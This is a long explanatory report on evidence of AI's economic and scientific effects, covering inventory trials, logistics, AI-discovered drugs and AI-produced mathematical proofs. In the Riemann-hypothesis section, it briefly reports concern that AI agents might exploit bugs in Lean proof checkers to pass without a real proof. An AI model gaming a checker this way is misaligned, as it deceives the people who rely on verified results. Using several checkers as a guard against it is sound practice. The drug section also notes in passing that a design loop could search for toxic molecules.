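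Amazon ran one of the first large trials of a system that learns how much stock to order. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) describes that trial and two later ones, which compared learned ordering with a base-stock rule for several months across thousands of products. In the first trial, stock fell by 15.2 per cent with no clear change in the financial score that the system was designed to maximise. The later trials used a version trained on a more realistic simulation of how deliveries arrive. This version raised the score by 3.5 and 2.7 per cent while holding 11.1 and 3.3 per cent more stock. A reduction in stock is a poor measure of success if the shop was already holding too little.

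JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer and an early user of machine learning to order stock, tested a newer system on 331 snack products in September 2025. *ORPR* (2025) reports that these products spent 5.3 fewer days in stock than similar products under the old system, had 30 per cent lower holding costs, and were available to customers more often. But JD.com's managers chose the products and the researchers then matched them with similar ones, so the evidence is weaker than if products had been assigned at random.

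When the researchers also allowed for each group's results a year earlier, the gain shrank to 4.1 days. Holding costs had risen by 3.7 per cent for the products under AI and by 22 per cent for the others, so costs for the AI group were 15 per cent lower than if they had risen at the same rate as the others. That is half the headline figure. The study presents this adjusted comparison as proof that the system caused the improvement. It is better evidence than the simple comparison, but a single month of snack sales can't rule out other differences between the groups.

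Alibaba's gains from a new stock-ordering system shrank much more when the company expanded it beyond a pilot. In *DeepStock* (2026), Xie, Hao and colleagues, some of whom work for Alibaba, describe the system, which now orders stock for every product Alibaba manages on its shopping site Tmall, over a million combinations of product and warehouse. In the July 2024 pilot, the time goods spent in stock fell by 9.5 days relative to other products, but Alibaba had deliberately picked problem products with a lot of room for improvement. When it extended the system to nearly everything in April 2025, the gain was 1 day for international products and 2 days for domestic ones, with no change in how often products ran out. Almost no products were left under the old system by then, so the researchers had to simulate what it would have ordered for comparison.

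| Trial | Headline result | Result of the stricter or broader comparison |
|---|---|---|
| JD.com, days in stock | 5.3 fewer | 4.1 fewer |
| JD.com, holding cost | 30% lower | about 15% lower |
| Alibaba, days in stock, international products | 9.5 fewer | 1 fewer |

Alibaba estimates that the rollout removed 350 million of its 5 billion yuan of stock, saving 13.3 million yuan (just under $2 million) a year in the cost of capital. The estimate excludes savings on warehouse space. For a company of Alibaba's size, this is a worthwhile improvement to an already efficient process, but far from a transformation.

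Alibaba's previous learned system needed a separate model for each group of products and a dedicated team of scientists to maintain them, so much of the catalogue stayed on simpler methods. In the new system, which covers the full catalogue, the network chooses only the stock target, and ordinary subtraction gives the order. This prevents obvious blunders, such as reordering something that already fills a warehouse, and lets one model handle both bestsellers and obscure items. Amazon's researchers take a similar approach in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025), which builds known properties of good ordering rules into the network, so the results at both companies are partly due to decades of pre-AI mathematics.

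### Why stock trials can mislead

Even random assignment can give a wrong answer in a warehouse, because unsold stock carries over from one period to the next. Suppose a shop alternates weekly between a new forecasting system and the old one. If the new system leaves fewer unsold goods, the old one starts its week with less stock, while the new one starts with the old one's surplus. *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (2025) shows in simulations, some based on real shop data, that this carry-over can make a trial overstate the benefit of a more precise forecast and understate the benefit of one that corrects a habit of ordering too little.

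Assigning products rather than weeks avoids the carry-over but biases the comparison when the products share a full warehouse. If the system orders more of the products assigned to it, less space is left for the comparison group, so part of the system's apparent gain comes from the comparison group doing worse.

### Advice that people may ignore

Much logistics software gives instructions to workers, so its benefit depends on whether they follow them. In a trial published in 2022, Sun, Zhang, Hu and Van Mieghem studied packing at Alibaba's warehouses, where software tells workers which box to use and how to fit the items in. Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, often taking a bigger box because the recommended one was awkward to fill. The researchers trained a model to predict which packages this would happen with and changed the instructions for those packages,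 for example by recommending a larger box.

The researchers then assigned orders at random to the old software or the new. Among the packages that the model had flagged, the share that workers moved to a bigger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and packing took 4.5 per cent less time. The new instructions worked better because they allowed for what workers would actually do, even though they used space less efficiently in theory.

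*AI, Skill, and Productivity* (Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2022) examines an app for taxi drivers in Japan that predicts where customers will be and suggests a route through those streets. In an early draft, the app shortened the search for a customer by 5 per cent on average. According to the University of Tokyo (2022), low-skilled drivers became about 7 per cent more productive, while highly skilled drivers saw no significant gain, presumably because they already knew where to look. The productivity gap between the two groups narrowed by 14 per cent, much as it did among the customer-support agents.

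Yet many of the less skilled drivers, who had the most to gain, did not use the app, as the University of Tokyo reported when the study appeared in a journal in 2025. The figures also don't measure what would happen if every driver used it. A driver who finds a customer sooner may only be taking one whom another taxi would have picked up. The city as a whole would benefit only when customers would otherwise have waited longer or given up.

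### Robots and driverless lorries

Controlled experiments have produced much less evidence about machines that move goods than about software that plans. Most published figures on these machines come from the companies that build or own them.

Amazon has the largest known fleet of warehouse robots. In July 2025 it announced its millionth robot and an AI model to coordinate the fleet's movements, which it said would make the robots' travel 10 per cent more efficient. That figure covers only the robots' journeys. If those journeys made up a quarter of the time an order spends in the building, cutting their duration by 10 per cent would shorten the whole process by 2.5 per cent.

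Independent researchers Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran compared injury records from Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Severe injuries were roughly 40 per cent lower with robots, but minor injuries were roughly three-quarters higher. A likely reason is that robots remove much of the walking and heavy lifting but leave people repeating the same movements at a faster pace. Figures for parcels handled per worker would not show either effect.

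Driverless lorries could bring a larger gain because they could run for more hours a day. American rules allow a lorry driver at most 11 hours at the wheel before a 10-hour break, so a lorry that needed no driver and stopped only for fuel and loading could cover nearly twice the distance in a day. In the spring of 2025 Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the lorry's manufacturer, PACCAR, although Aurora said the system did not need one. The lorry could still drive itself, but the operator lost most of the saving in wages.

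Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, a robot-control model, and reported a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts with 96 per cent success. That is impressive for a general-purpose machine in a working factory, but it still fails once in every 25 attempts. If a job needed ten successful picks in a row, the robot would complete it only about two-thirds of the time (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). A factory would also need to know how fast the robot works, what it costs and who would deal with its failures. Because Google DeepMind builds the model, an independent trial against human packers or conventional robot arms would be much more informative.

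### How far the results carry over

Office trials go out of date quickly. The customer-support assistant predates ChatGPT, and METR's first trial tested models that were several generations old by late 2026, so the results are a poor guide to what current systems can do. They are more useful for predicting who benefits, since novices also gained most among taxi drivers, who used a completely different kind of AI. That pattern may be weakening, since Demirer and colleagues found that the most active developers also gained substantially, although the effects were larger among less active ones.

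Findings on stock control should stay valid for longer because they depend less on the latest models, but stock control also has less room for improvement. Even the best possible forecast might show only that a shop will probably sell between 80 and 120 kettles next week, so the shop would need spare stock in case sales were high. To hold much less stock, it would need suppliers who deliver faster.

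Vehicles and buildings impose similar limits. Suppose a delivery driver spends two hours of an eight-hour shift driving and six parking, climbing stairs and handing over parcels. A route that cut driving time by 10 per cent would save 12 minutes. Saving more would require a different system, such as lockers where customers collect their parcels, and someone would have to find sites for the lockers and pay for them.

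Trials rarely test changes of that kind, because they hold the rest of the workplace fixed to isolate the effect of one tool. Like the task-by-task estimates, they probably understate what AI could do for a firm that reorganised around it. They may also overstate what most firms will gain before they reorganise, since companies that host trials tend to have good data and engineers to spare. Warehouse owners can replace a forecasting program overnight, but they also face delays that software firms do not, because a building designed around robots takes years to plan and build, and the robots must meet safety rules before people can work beside them.

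## Clinical trials of drugs discovered with AI

Regulators won't approve a new medicine without controlled experiments, so claims about AI in drug discovery face a stricter test than claims about office software. The test is also much slower, since a drug usually takes ten to fifteen years to develop. As of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, no drug discovered with AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The candidate closest to approval is due for a decision in early 2027, and people who worked on it disagree about how much AI contributed.

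### From a target to an approved drug

Most drug projects begin with a target, usually a protein whose activity contributes to a disease. Chemists then look for a molecule that attaches to the protein and changes what it does. The molecule also has to reach the right organ and last long enough in the body to work, without affecting other proteins. After testing the best candidates in cells and animals, a company asks a regulator for permission to try one in people.

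Phase I trials look for a safe dose in 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers. In Phase II, up to several hundred patients take the drug, and doctors get their first real indication of whether it works. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years. The regulator then reviews all the evidence.

Companies use AI at nearly every step before human trials. Some programs rank possible drug targets by how strongly data from patients' tissue and genes link them to a disease. Others predict a protein's shape, as AlphaFold does, or propose molecules and estimate how they will behave in the body.

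Molecule design usually runs as a loop. A generative model might propose 100,000 molecules, which other models score for how tightly they would bind the target, how toxic they are likely to be and how hard they would be to make. Chemists make and test the best 50, and engineers retrain the models on the results before the next round. Making a molecule costs far more than scoring one, so the loop saves money by reducing the number of bad ones that chemists make. According to Santoro (2026), the company Absci can design a working antibody by testing fewer than a hundred candidates, whereas the older approach was to screen millions of chemical compounds. Someone could also use the loop to look for poisons by giving toxic molecules higher scores.

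AI models have far less data for choosing which proteins to target than for designing molecules. A laboratory can measure within days how well a molecule attaches to a protein, but researchers usually don't learn whether blocking that protein helps patients until Phase II trials, years later, and each project adds just one result.

### What counts as "AI-discovered"

There is no agreement on how much of this work AI must do before a drug counts as AI-discovered. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes programmes in which IQVIA, a health-data company, had verified the use of AI. The largest share used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target. Fewer used it to find the target, and only a handful did both. A drug for a known target has an advantage, because earlier research has already removed some of the doubt about whether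 the target matters.

The loose label also makes it easy for companies to claim to be first. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient in what it called the world's first Phase III trial of a generative-AI-driven drug. But in January Generate Biomedicines had already begun Phase III trials of GB-0895, an asthma antibody that it describes as "optimized using AI". Insilico's claim therefore depends on whether an antibody optimised with AI counts as a generative-AI-driven drug.

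### Rentosertib

Insilico's rentosertib has the strongest claim to being discovered with AI, because the company used AI to find both the target and the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which the lungs scar for no known reason. Insilico's software used data from scarred tissue to identify an enzyme called TNIK, which one of the trial's lead investigators says nobody had previously linked to fibrosis. Generative models then proposed molecules to fit the enzyme. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, rentosertib forms hydrogen bonds at the enzyme's "hinge", and a water-repelling part of the molecule fills a deep pocket.

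Insilico took about 18 months to go from searching for a target to having a candidate ready for formal safety tests, as Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2025) report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. Santoro says this early work traditionally took four to six years. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* gives a typical time of two and a half to four years, which would make the saving smaller but still considerable. Insilico then tested the candidate's safety in 78 healthy people.

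The first trial in patients was a Phase IIa trial in China, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. Patients could continue their usual medicines. The table shows the side effects reported in AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025).

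| Group | Patients | Had any adverse event | Had a serious adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 patients |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% | 2 patients |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% | 4 patients |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% | 7 patients |

Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 60 mg group (95 per cent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9 ml). In the placebo group it fell by an average of 20.3 ml, with an interval from a fall of 116.1 ml to a rise of 75.6 ml. A rise is remarkable because the disease normally only gets worse.

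The evidence is still limited. The difference between the two groups is about 119 ml, but a rough calculation from their separate intervals gives a range from slightly below zero to about 250 ml, so chance could explain it. The 60 mg group was also the best of three, and the more doses a trial includes, the more likely one is to do well by chance. That group also had the most serious adverse events. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment, and the quality-of-life data were largely inconclusive.

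This trial showed that AI can help design a drug that most patients tolerate for 12 weeks. McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, argues that the trial settled whether AI can identify a target and design a molecule, but a target is only worth identifying if acting on it helps patients. The trial can't establish that because it was small and mainly tested safety.

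The Phase III trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals and clinics, each treated for 52 weeks. Its main measure is how fast patients' forced vital capacity declines over the year, and it will also record how long they go before their disease progresses. The design is similar to that of the trial that supported the FDA's approval of another fibrosis drug, nerandomilast, in October 2025. The main results are due around October 2029.

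### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill owned by the Japanese company Takeda, is much further along. In two Phase III trials, 69 to 71 per cent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 per cent on a placebo. Another trial compared it with deucravacitinib, a Bristol Myers Squibb pill that blocks the same protein, TYK2. *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (Stein Gold, 2026) reports that 36.5 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9 per cent on deucravacitinib. The FDA is giving zasocitinib priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

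If the FDA approves zasocitinib, some people will call it the first approved AI drug. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it with Schrödinger, a company that makes chemistry software, and Extrapolations' *Selective TYK2 Inhibition* gives Schrödinger's account of the work. The team chose TYK2 as its target in 2011, when genetic evidence already tied it to immune diseases. TYK2 has three close relatives with almost the same active site, so a drug that blocked one tended to block the others and cause side effects. The team had already designed a molecule for that site when researchers at Bristol Myers Squibb showed that a drug could target TYK2 more selectively at a different site. The team switched to the new site and used simulations of the forces between atoms to assess more than 13,000 compounds, work that would have taken over five years in a laboratory.

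In its account, Schrödinger credits physics and never mentions AI. Other descriptions also mention machine learning, which makes predictions from patterns in past data rather than from physical laws. Graham Heap, a Takeda vice president, told Dermatology Times that AI let researchers design and screen far more compounds. But Peter Tummino, who runs research at Nimbus, said "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020.

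Tummino's caution seems right, since people chose the target, a competitor found the better binding site and most of the distinctive work was physical simulation. "Computer-designed" would be a fairer description. The drug is still relevant to what AI might achieve, because generative models aim to improve the same step, molecular design. Stein Gold, who led the trial against deucravacitinib, attributes zasocitinib's advantage to how selectively it blocks TYK2 and how long the effect lasts. If that is correct, better molecular design more than doubled the share of patients whose skin cleared completely, without a new target.

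### The failures

Verge Genomics used AI to identify VRG50635, a candidate drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. Bilodeau (2026) notes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that it never got beyond an early-stage trial. Recursion, one of the best-known companies in the field, dropped its leading AI-discovered programme in 2025 after early signs of a benefit failed to hold up. Rentosertib's Phase III trial could also fail, since a promising result in a small group often shrinks when researchers follow more patients for longer.

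Schrödinger stopped developing SGR-2921, a drug for acute leukaemia, in August 2025 after two patients died in the Phase I trial and investigators judged that the drug had contributed. The company had designed it with the same kind of software that produced zasocitinib, so anyone who counts zasocitinib as a success for AI should also count SGR-2921 as a failure.

That rule is easy to break by accident. Schrödinger described zasocitinib as a triumph of physics after Takeda agreed to buy it in December 2022. The AI label became prominent later, as the drug approached the market. Abandoned drugs are rarely relabelled in this way, so a list of "AI drugs" compiled after the results are known will tend to contain too many successes.

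### Success rates by phase

In 2024, Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues made the first systematic count of clinical trial results for AI-discovered molecules, in a study led by the Boston Consulting Group. According to Santoro's summary, about two dozen of these molecules had gone through Phase I, and 80 to 90 per cent succeeded, compared with a historical norm of about half. In Phase II the success rate was about 40 per cent.

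Santoro calls 40 per cent the industry's ordinary rate, but BioSpace, reporting an analysis by the investment-data firm PitchBook, treats it as an improvement on an industry average of 29 per cent. PitchBook also noted that AI-focused companies had completed only ten trials. If the 40 per cent means four successes in ten, it is weak evidence either way, because drugs with a true success rate of 29 per cent would do at least that well about one time in three.

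The Phase I result is harder to attribute to chance. A rate in that range means about 21 successes among 24 molecules, which would almost never happen if the true rate were 52 per cent. However, according to the FDA's guide, about 70 per cent of drugs move on from Phase I. If that were the true rate, 21 or more successes would occur by chance about one time in 25, and the advantage of AI-discovered drugs would be much smaller.

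IQVIA's 2026 comparison handles this problem better because it compares AI-enabled programmes at small, young drug companies with other programmes at companies of the same type and size. Over the latest three years, 75 per cent of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in Phase I, which Roland calls a substantial advantage. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, and too few programmes had reached Phase III to compare. Roland adds that the AI group was small and that success rates across the industry had not changed.

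Roland finds the Phase II result reassuring. If AI were merely getting weak candidates through Phase I, more of them should fail in Phase II, and they don't. This is a fair point, but matching companies by size doesn't ensure that their drugs are comparable. AI companies often choose well-studied targets, for which researchers already know many of the safety problems. A company whose share price depends on its AI may also be more willing to continue testing a drug after a mediocre Phase I result, and that decision would count as a success in the statistics.

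All these figures are for drugs discovered with older AI. Zasocitinib dates from 2020, and a drug designed with the AI of late 2026 is unlikely to have Phase II results before the end of the decade. The trials show which part of the process earlier AI failed to improve, but not how good current AI is at drug discovery.

### What a better Phase I rate is worth

The chance that a drug entering Phase I reaches the market is the product of its chances at each stage. The trade association BIO, which tracked trials from 2011 to 2020, found that about 52 per cent of drugs passed Phase I, 29 per cent passed Phase II, 58 per cent passed Phase III and 91 per cent of those then won approval:

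0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91 = 0.08, or 8 per cent

The table shows what happens when AI improves one or both of the first two phases. Its last column includes the trials of drugs that fail, and uses Santoro's average costs of $4 million for a Phase I trial, $13 million for Phase II and at least $20 million for Phase III.

| | Phase I success | Phase II success | Overall success | Trial costs per approved drug |
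|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical rates | 52% | 29% | 8% | $173 million |
| Better Phase I | 85% | 29% | 13% | $154 million |
| Better Phase II | 52% | 40% | 11% | $136 million |
| Both | 85% | 40% | 18% | $122 million |

Raising Phase I success to 85 per cent improves a drug's overall chance of approval more than raising Phase II success to 40 per cent, but saves only about half as much money. At historical rates, a company needs 12.6 drugs in Phase I and 6.5 in Phase II to get one approval. With the better Phase I rate, it needs 7.7 in Phase I but still 6.5 in Phase II, so the company avoids only the cheapest trials. A better Phase II rate reduces the number of drugs needed in both phases.

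The dollar figures are useful only for comparing the rows. Estimates of the full cost of a new drug, such as the $2.6 billion that Santoro cites, also include laboratory research and the returns investors give up while they wait, and they assume more expensive trials.

The 18 per cent in the last row matches the upper end of the forecasts from both the Boston Consulting Group and PitchBook, but not all of it should be credited to AI. If the ordinary Phase II rate is 40 per cent, as Santoro says, drugs discovered without AI would already have an 11 per cent chance, and AI would account for the increase from 11 to 18 per cent.

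### What would shorten the trials

Santoro says that drugs fail because either the molecule or the idea behind it is wrong. AI has helped much more with the first problem than with the second, so the main bottleneck is now in Phase II, where a drug for the wrong target fails however well designed it is. Santoro leaves open whether AI can do much about this, because knowledge of how diseases work is patchy and the data are noisy. Better predictions might require new experiments rather than better analysis of existing data.

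Drug development is also slow. Roland reports that total development time in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade, because trials took longer, partly due to slow recruitment, and companies left longer gaps between them. Rentosertib's Phase III trial will take about 37 months from its first patient to its main results, but each patient takes the drug for only 12 months. Finding patients and analysing data will take up most of the other 25 months. AI that searched medical records for eligible patients could shorten that period, if hospitals allowed the search and patients agreed to join.

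The 12 months of treatment are harder to shorten. Lung function declines slowly in this disease, so researchers running a short trial can easily mistake a temporary change for a lasting one. A biomarker that reliably predicted later decline, such as the level of a substance in the blood, would let them judge the drug sooner. But to prove that the biomarker was reliable, researchers would first have to follow patients long enough to see who got worse, and regulators would then have to accept it in place of the usual measure.

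Choosing patients better could make trials much smaller. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the average effect. If a drug helps only half of patients, the average effect is half the effect in those it helps, so the trial needs four times as many people. A test that identified these patients in advance could therefore reduce a trial of 1,200 patients to 300, though doctors would have to screen about 600 to find them.

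Smaller trials provide less evidence about safety. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, researchers must give the drug to about 3,000 people. A regulator could approve the drug sooner on less evidence and require the company to monitor patients afterwards, but some rare side effects would then first appear in ordinary patients rather than trial volunteers.

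## Case reports and publication records from scientific research

The claim that AI is transformative depends most on its effect on research, because faster invention can keep growth higher in every sector, while a better tool for one industry raises output only once. If AI's help to researchers raised the growth of total factor productivity from 1 to 2 per cent a year, the economy would be 34 per cent more productive after 30 years than without that help.

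Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that the productivity of American research halves about every 13 years. If AI doubled researchers' productivity once, it would therefore offset only about 13 years of decline. AI would have to keep improving research to raise growth for longer than that.

### Four mathematical results

The most striking discoveries of 2026 were in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Authors write a theorem and its proof as code in a language called Lean, and a small program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier ones. Writing proofs this way used to take too long for most research. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to put one 166-page OpenAI proof into Lean, a task that took OpenAI 17 hours. This probably exaggerates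 the time saved, since it compares hours of human work with elapsed time, and many AI agents may have worked at once.

That proof concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the equations can predict infinite speed at some point in a three-dimensional flow, which never happens in a real fluid. OpenAI announced in September that they can. According to Quanta Magazine, 10,000 AI agents found the proof under the direction of the company's mathematicians. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning what method he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denies this. If Buckmaster is right, people deserve more of the credit for the choice of approach than the announcement suggested.

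In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so at a typical moment the focusing is much milder than the worst case. Human mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. The AI proof covers every dimension and also settles two other famous conjectures. Yang Liang (2026), writing for the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that the proof depends on a newly constructed auxiliary equation, and that OpenAI had a Lean version the day after the original proof. The human contribution is hard to judge because OpenAI signs such papers only with its own name.

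The third result, also from OpenAI, solves half of a problem about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force. Physicists use the theory successfully, but nobody had shown that its quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI's models proved this for the pure theory, which covers the force's carriers but not ordinary matter. They did not determine whether the theory's lightest particle must have some minimum mass, which is the other half of the problem.

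Checking this proof took more than running Lean, because a correct proof can establish a weaker claim than the one intended. For example, using the number 6 to prove that some number is even does not prove that some number is divisible by four. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI's formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The five experts wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the construction rests.

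The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is the most famous of the four. It concerns the zeta function, which equals the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of *s* is above 1 and which mathematicians extend to other complex numbers. The hypothesis is that every *s* that makes the function zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of exactly ½. If this is true, prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. For example, about 37.6 billion primes lie below a trillion, and a standard estimate of that number would be off by at most about 1.1 million.

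Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released the proof in November after months of work with Claude. By his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he moved the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, concludes that current AI could not have done it alone. That seems likely, but nobody has reported having Claude work on the problem for as long without him. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also judges that this result needed its human expert more than other recent ones did.

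*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers checked a proof of 17 million lines, written in Lean, within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that experts had already vetted. Several independently written checkers accepted every step.

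Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's checkers that year, and that people began to worry an AI agent might exploit a bug to avoid writing a real proof. This was one reason the volunteers used so many checkers on the Riemann proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try to exploit a bug unless asked to, but he still wrote a checker with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, and the volunteers included it.

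### How often the attempts fail

Famous successes are weak evidence of how often AI succeeds. The best figure comes from the hundreds of papers that OpenAI released on 6 October. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372, or 9 per cent. OpenAI described 63 per cent of these results as complete solutions, which is about 6 per cent of all the problems posed.

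By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and another 14 had needed repairs. Only 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, the step at which the first Yang–Mills submission failed. Some of the 372 may still be wrong or answer a slightly different question.

Even so, 6 per cent would be an astonishing record for a human mathematician. These results also needed far less guidance than the Riemann proof. Torres (2026) notes in *No. 035* that most came from a single prompt. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent eleven times that per result, or about $1,100 to $11,000. The top of that range is about two months' pay for a junior researcher.

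### Proofs that nobody understands yet

A theorem can raise productivity only if someone uses it, and so far there is little sign of such use. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which engineers use constantly in signal processing, but the theoretical gain is so small that he doesn't expect anyone to deploy it soon. He is confident that useful applications would follow if mathematicians understood the new ideas in the papers.

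The closest thing to an exception may be OpenAI's disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any program can solve certain logic problems. Hundreds of papers had relied on it to argue that much faster programs for other tasks were impossible. Those arguments no longer hold, though Yang Liang notes that finding and using the faster programs will take much more research.

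Mathematicians have been slow to understand the new proofs. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reports that they learned little from the Navier–Stokes proof. Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and experts could not understand Alpöge's short outline. One told Quanta Magazine, "It reads like it was written by an insane person." In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls its own manuscripts "raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise groups to study them.

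De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a real proof must be intelligible and give people insight. That is a reasonable account of what mathematicians want from a proof, but a poor reason to dismiss the result. An engineer who needs to know whether a theorem is true can rely on the Lean check, and understanding may come later, as it already has for a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that OpenAI's AI proved earlier in the autumn. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through that proof. For the full hypothesis, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) expects the path to human understanding to be "arduous", and the institute's prize rules require broad acceptance as well as correctness.

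Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. About 70 per cent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before the October release, so they were not reacting to it. These are stated intentions, and worried people may have been keener to respond, so we can't infer from the survey how many will leave. The results suggest that AI could shrink the supply of people able to explain its proofs just as the number of proofs rises sharply.

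### Two results from the laboratory

Penadés, Gottweis and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a mechanism of gene transfer crucial to bacterial evolution*, tested Google's "AI co-scientist", a group of AI agents that propose hypotheses and criticise each other's. Penadés's team had spent years working out how certain pieces of parasitic DNA get into many different species of bacteria. Their unpublished answer was that the DNA packs itself into a shell and borrows tails from different viruses, and that each kind of tail lets it enter different bacteria. The team put the question to the AI, and within two days it ranked this explanation first among its hypotheses.

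The test was fairer than most because the full answer was not in print. However, an earlier paper by the same team had already described the borrowing of virus tails, and the AI had access to that paper. Researchers had also already done the experiments that showed the idea was right. The AI's ranking might have saved the team a long search for the idea, but they would still have had to do those experiments.

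A robotic laboratory in California, the A-Lab, tried to automate the experiments too. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and AI identified the products from how they scattered X-rays. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. Many of the compounds were probably known ones whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the software assumed. The robots did the physical work quickly, and the mistake was in interpreting the results. A Lean kernel would have rejected an equivalent mistake in a proof, but X-ray data have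 to be interpreted, which chemists normally do with some care.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has had more time to affect research than any other scientific AI tool. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding a protein's shape by experiment can take months or years.

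AlphaFold 2, the version that made the breakthrough in 2020, starts with a protein's amino acid sequence and looks up similar proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together as species evolve, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one can spoil the fit unless the other changes too. A neural network combines these clues with patterns it learned from about 170,000 known structures. It then places the atoms in space, refines the structure over several rounds and estimates how reliable each part is. DeepMind has released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

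AlphaFold's predictions are very good but still need checking. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2024) compared them with experimental data in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*. Even among the parts that AlphaFold rated most reliable, roughly a tenth had substantial errors. A biologist deciding which experiment to run next can tolerate this error rate, but it may be too high for a chemist designing a drug to fit a small pocket.

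AlphaFold seems to have led to more experiments rather than fewer. The Innovation Growth Lab (2025), in an evaluation that Google DeepMind commissioned, found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 per cent more new experimental structures than comparable researchers who did not. This is plausible because an approximate shape helps people interpret unclear experimental data. But researchers chose whether to use the tool, and the most productive may have adopted it first. The figure also covers only structures, and the drug trials show that a better-designed molecule does not guarantee a treatment that works.

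### More papers on fewer topics

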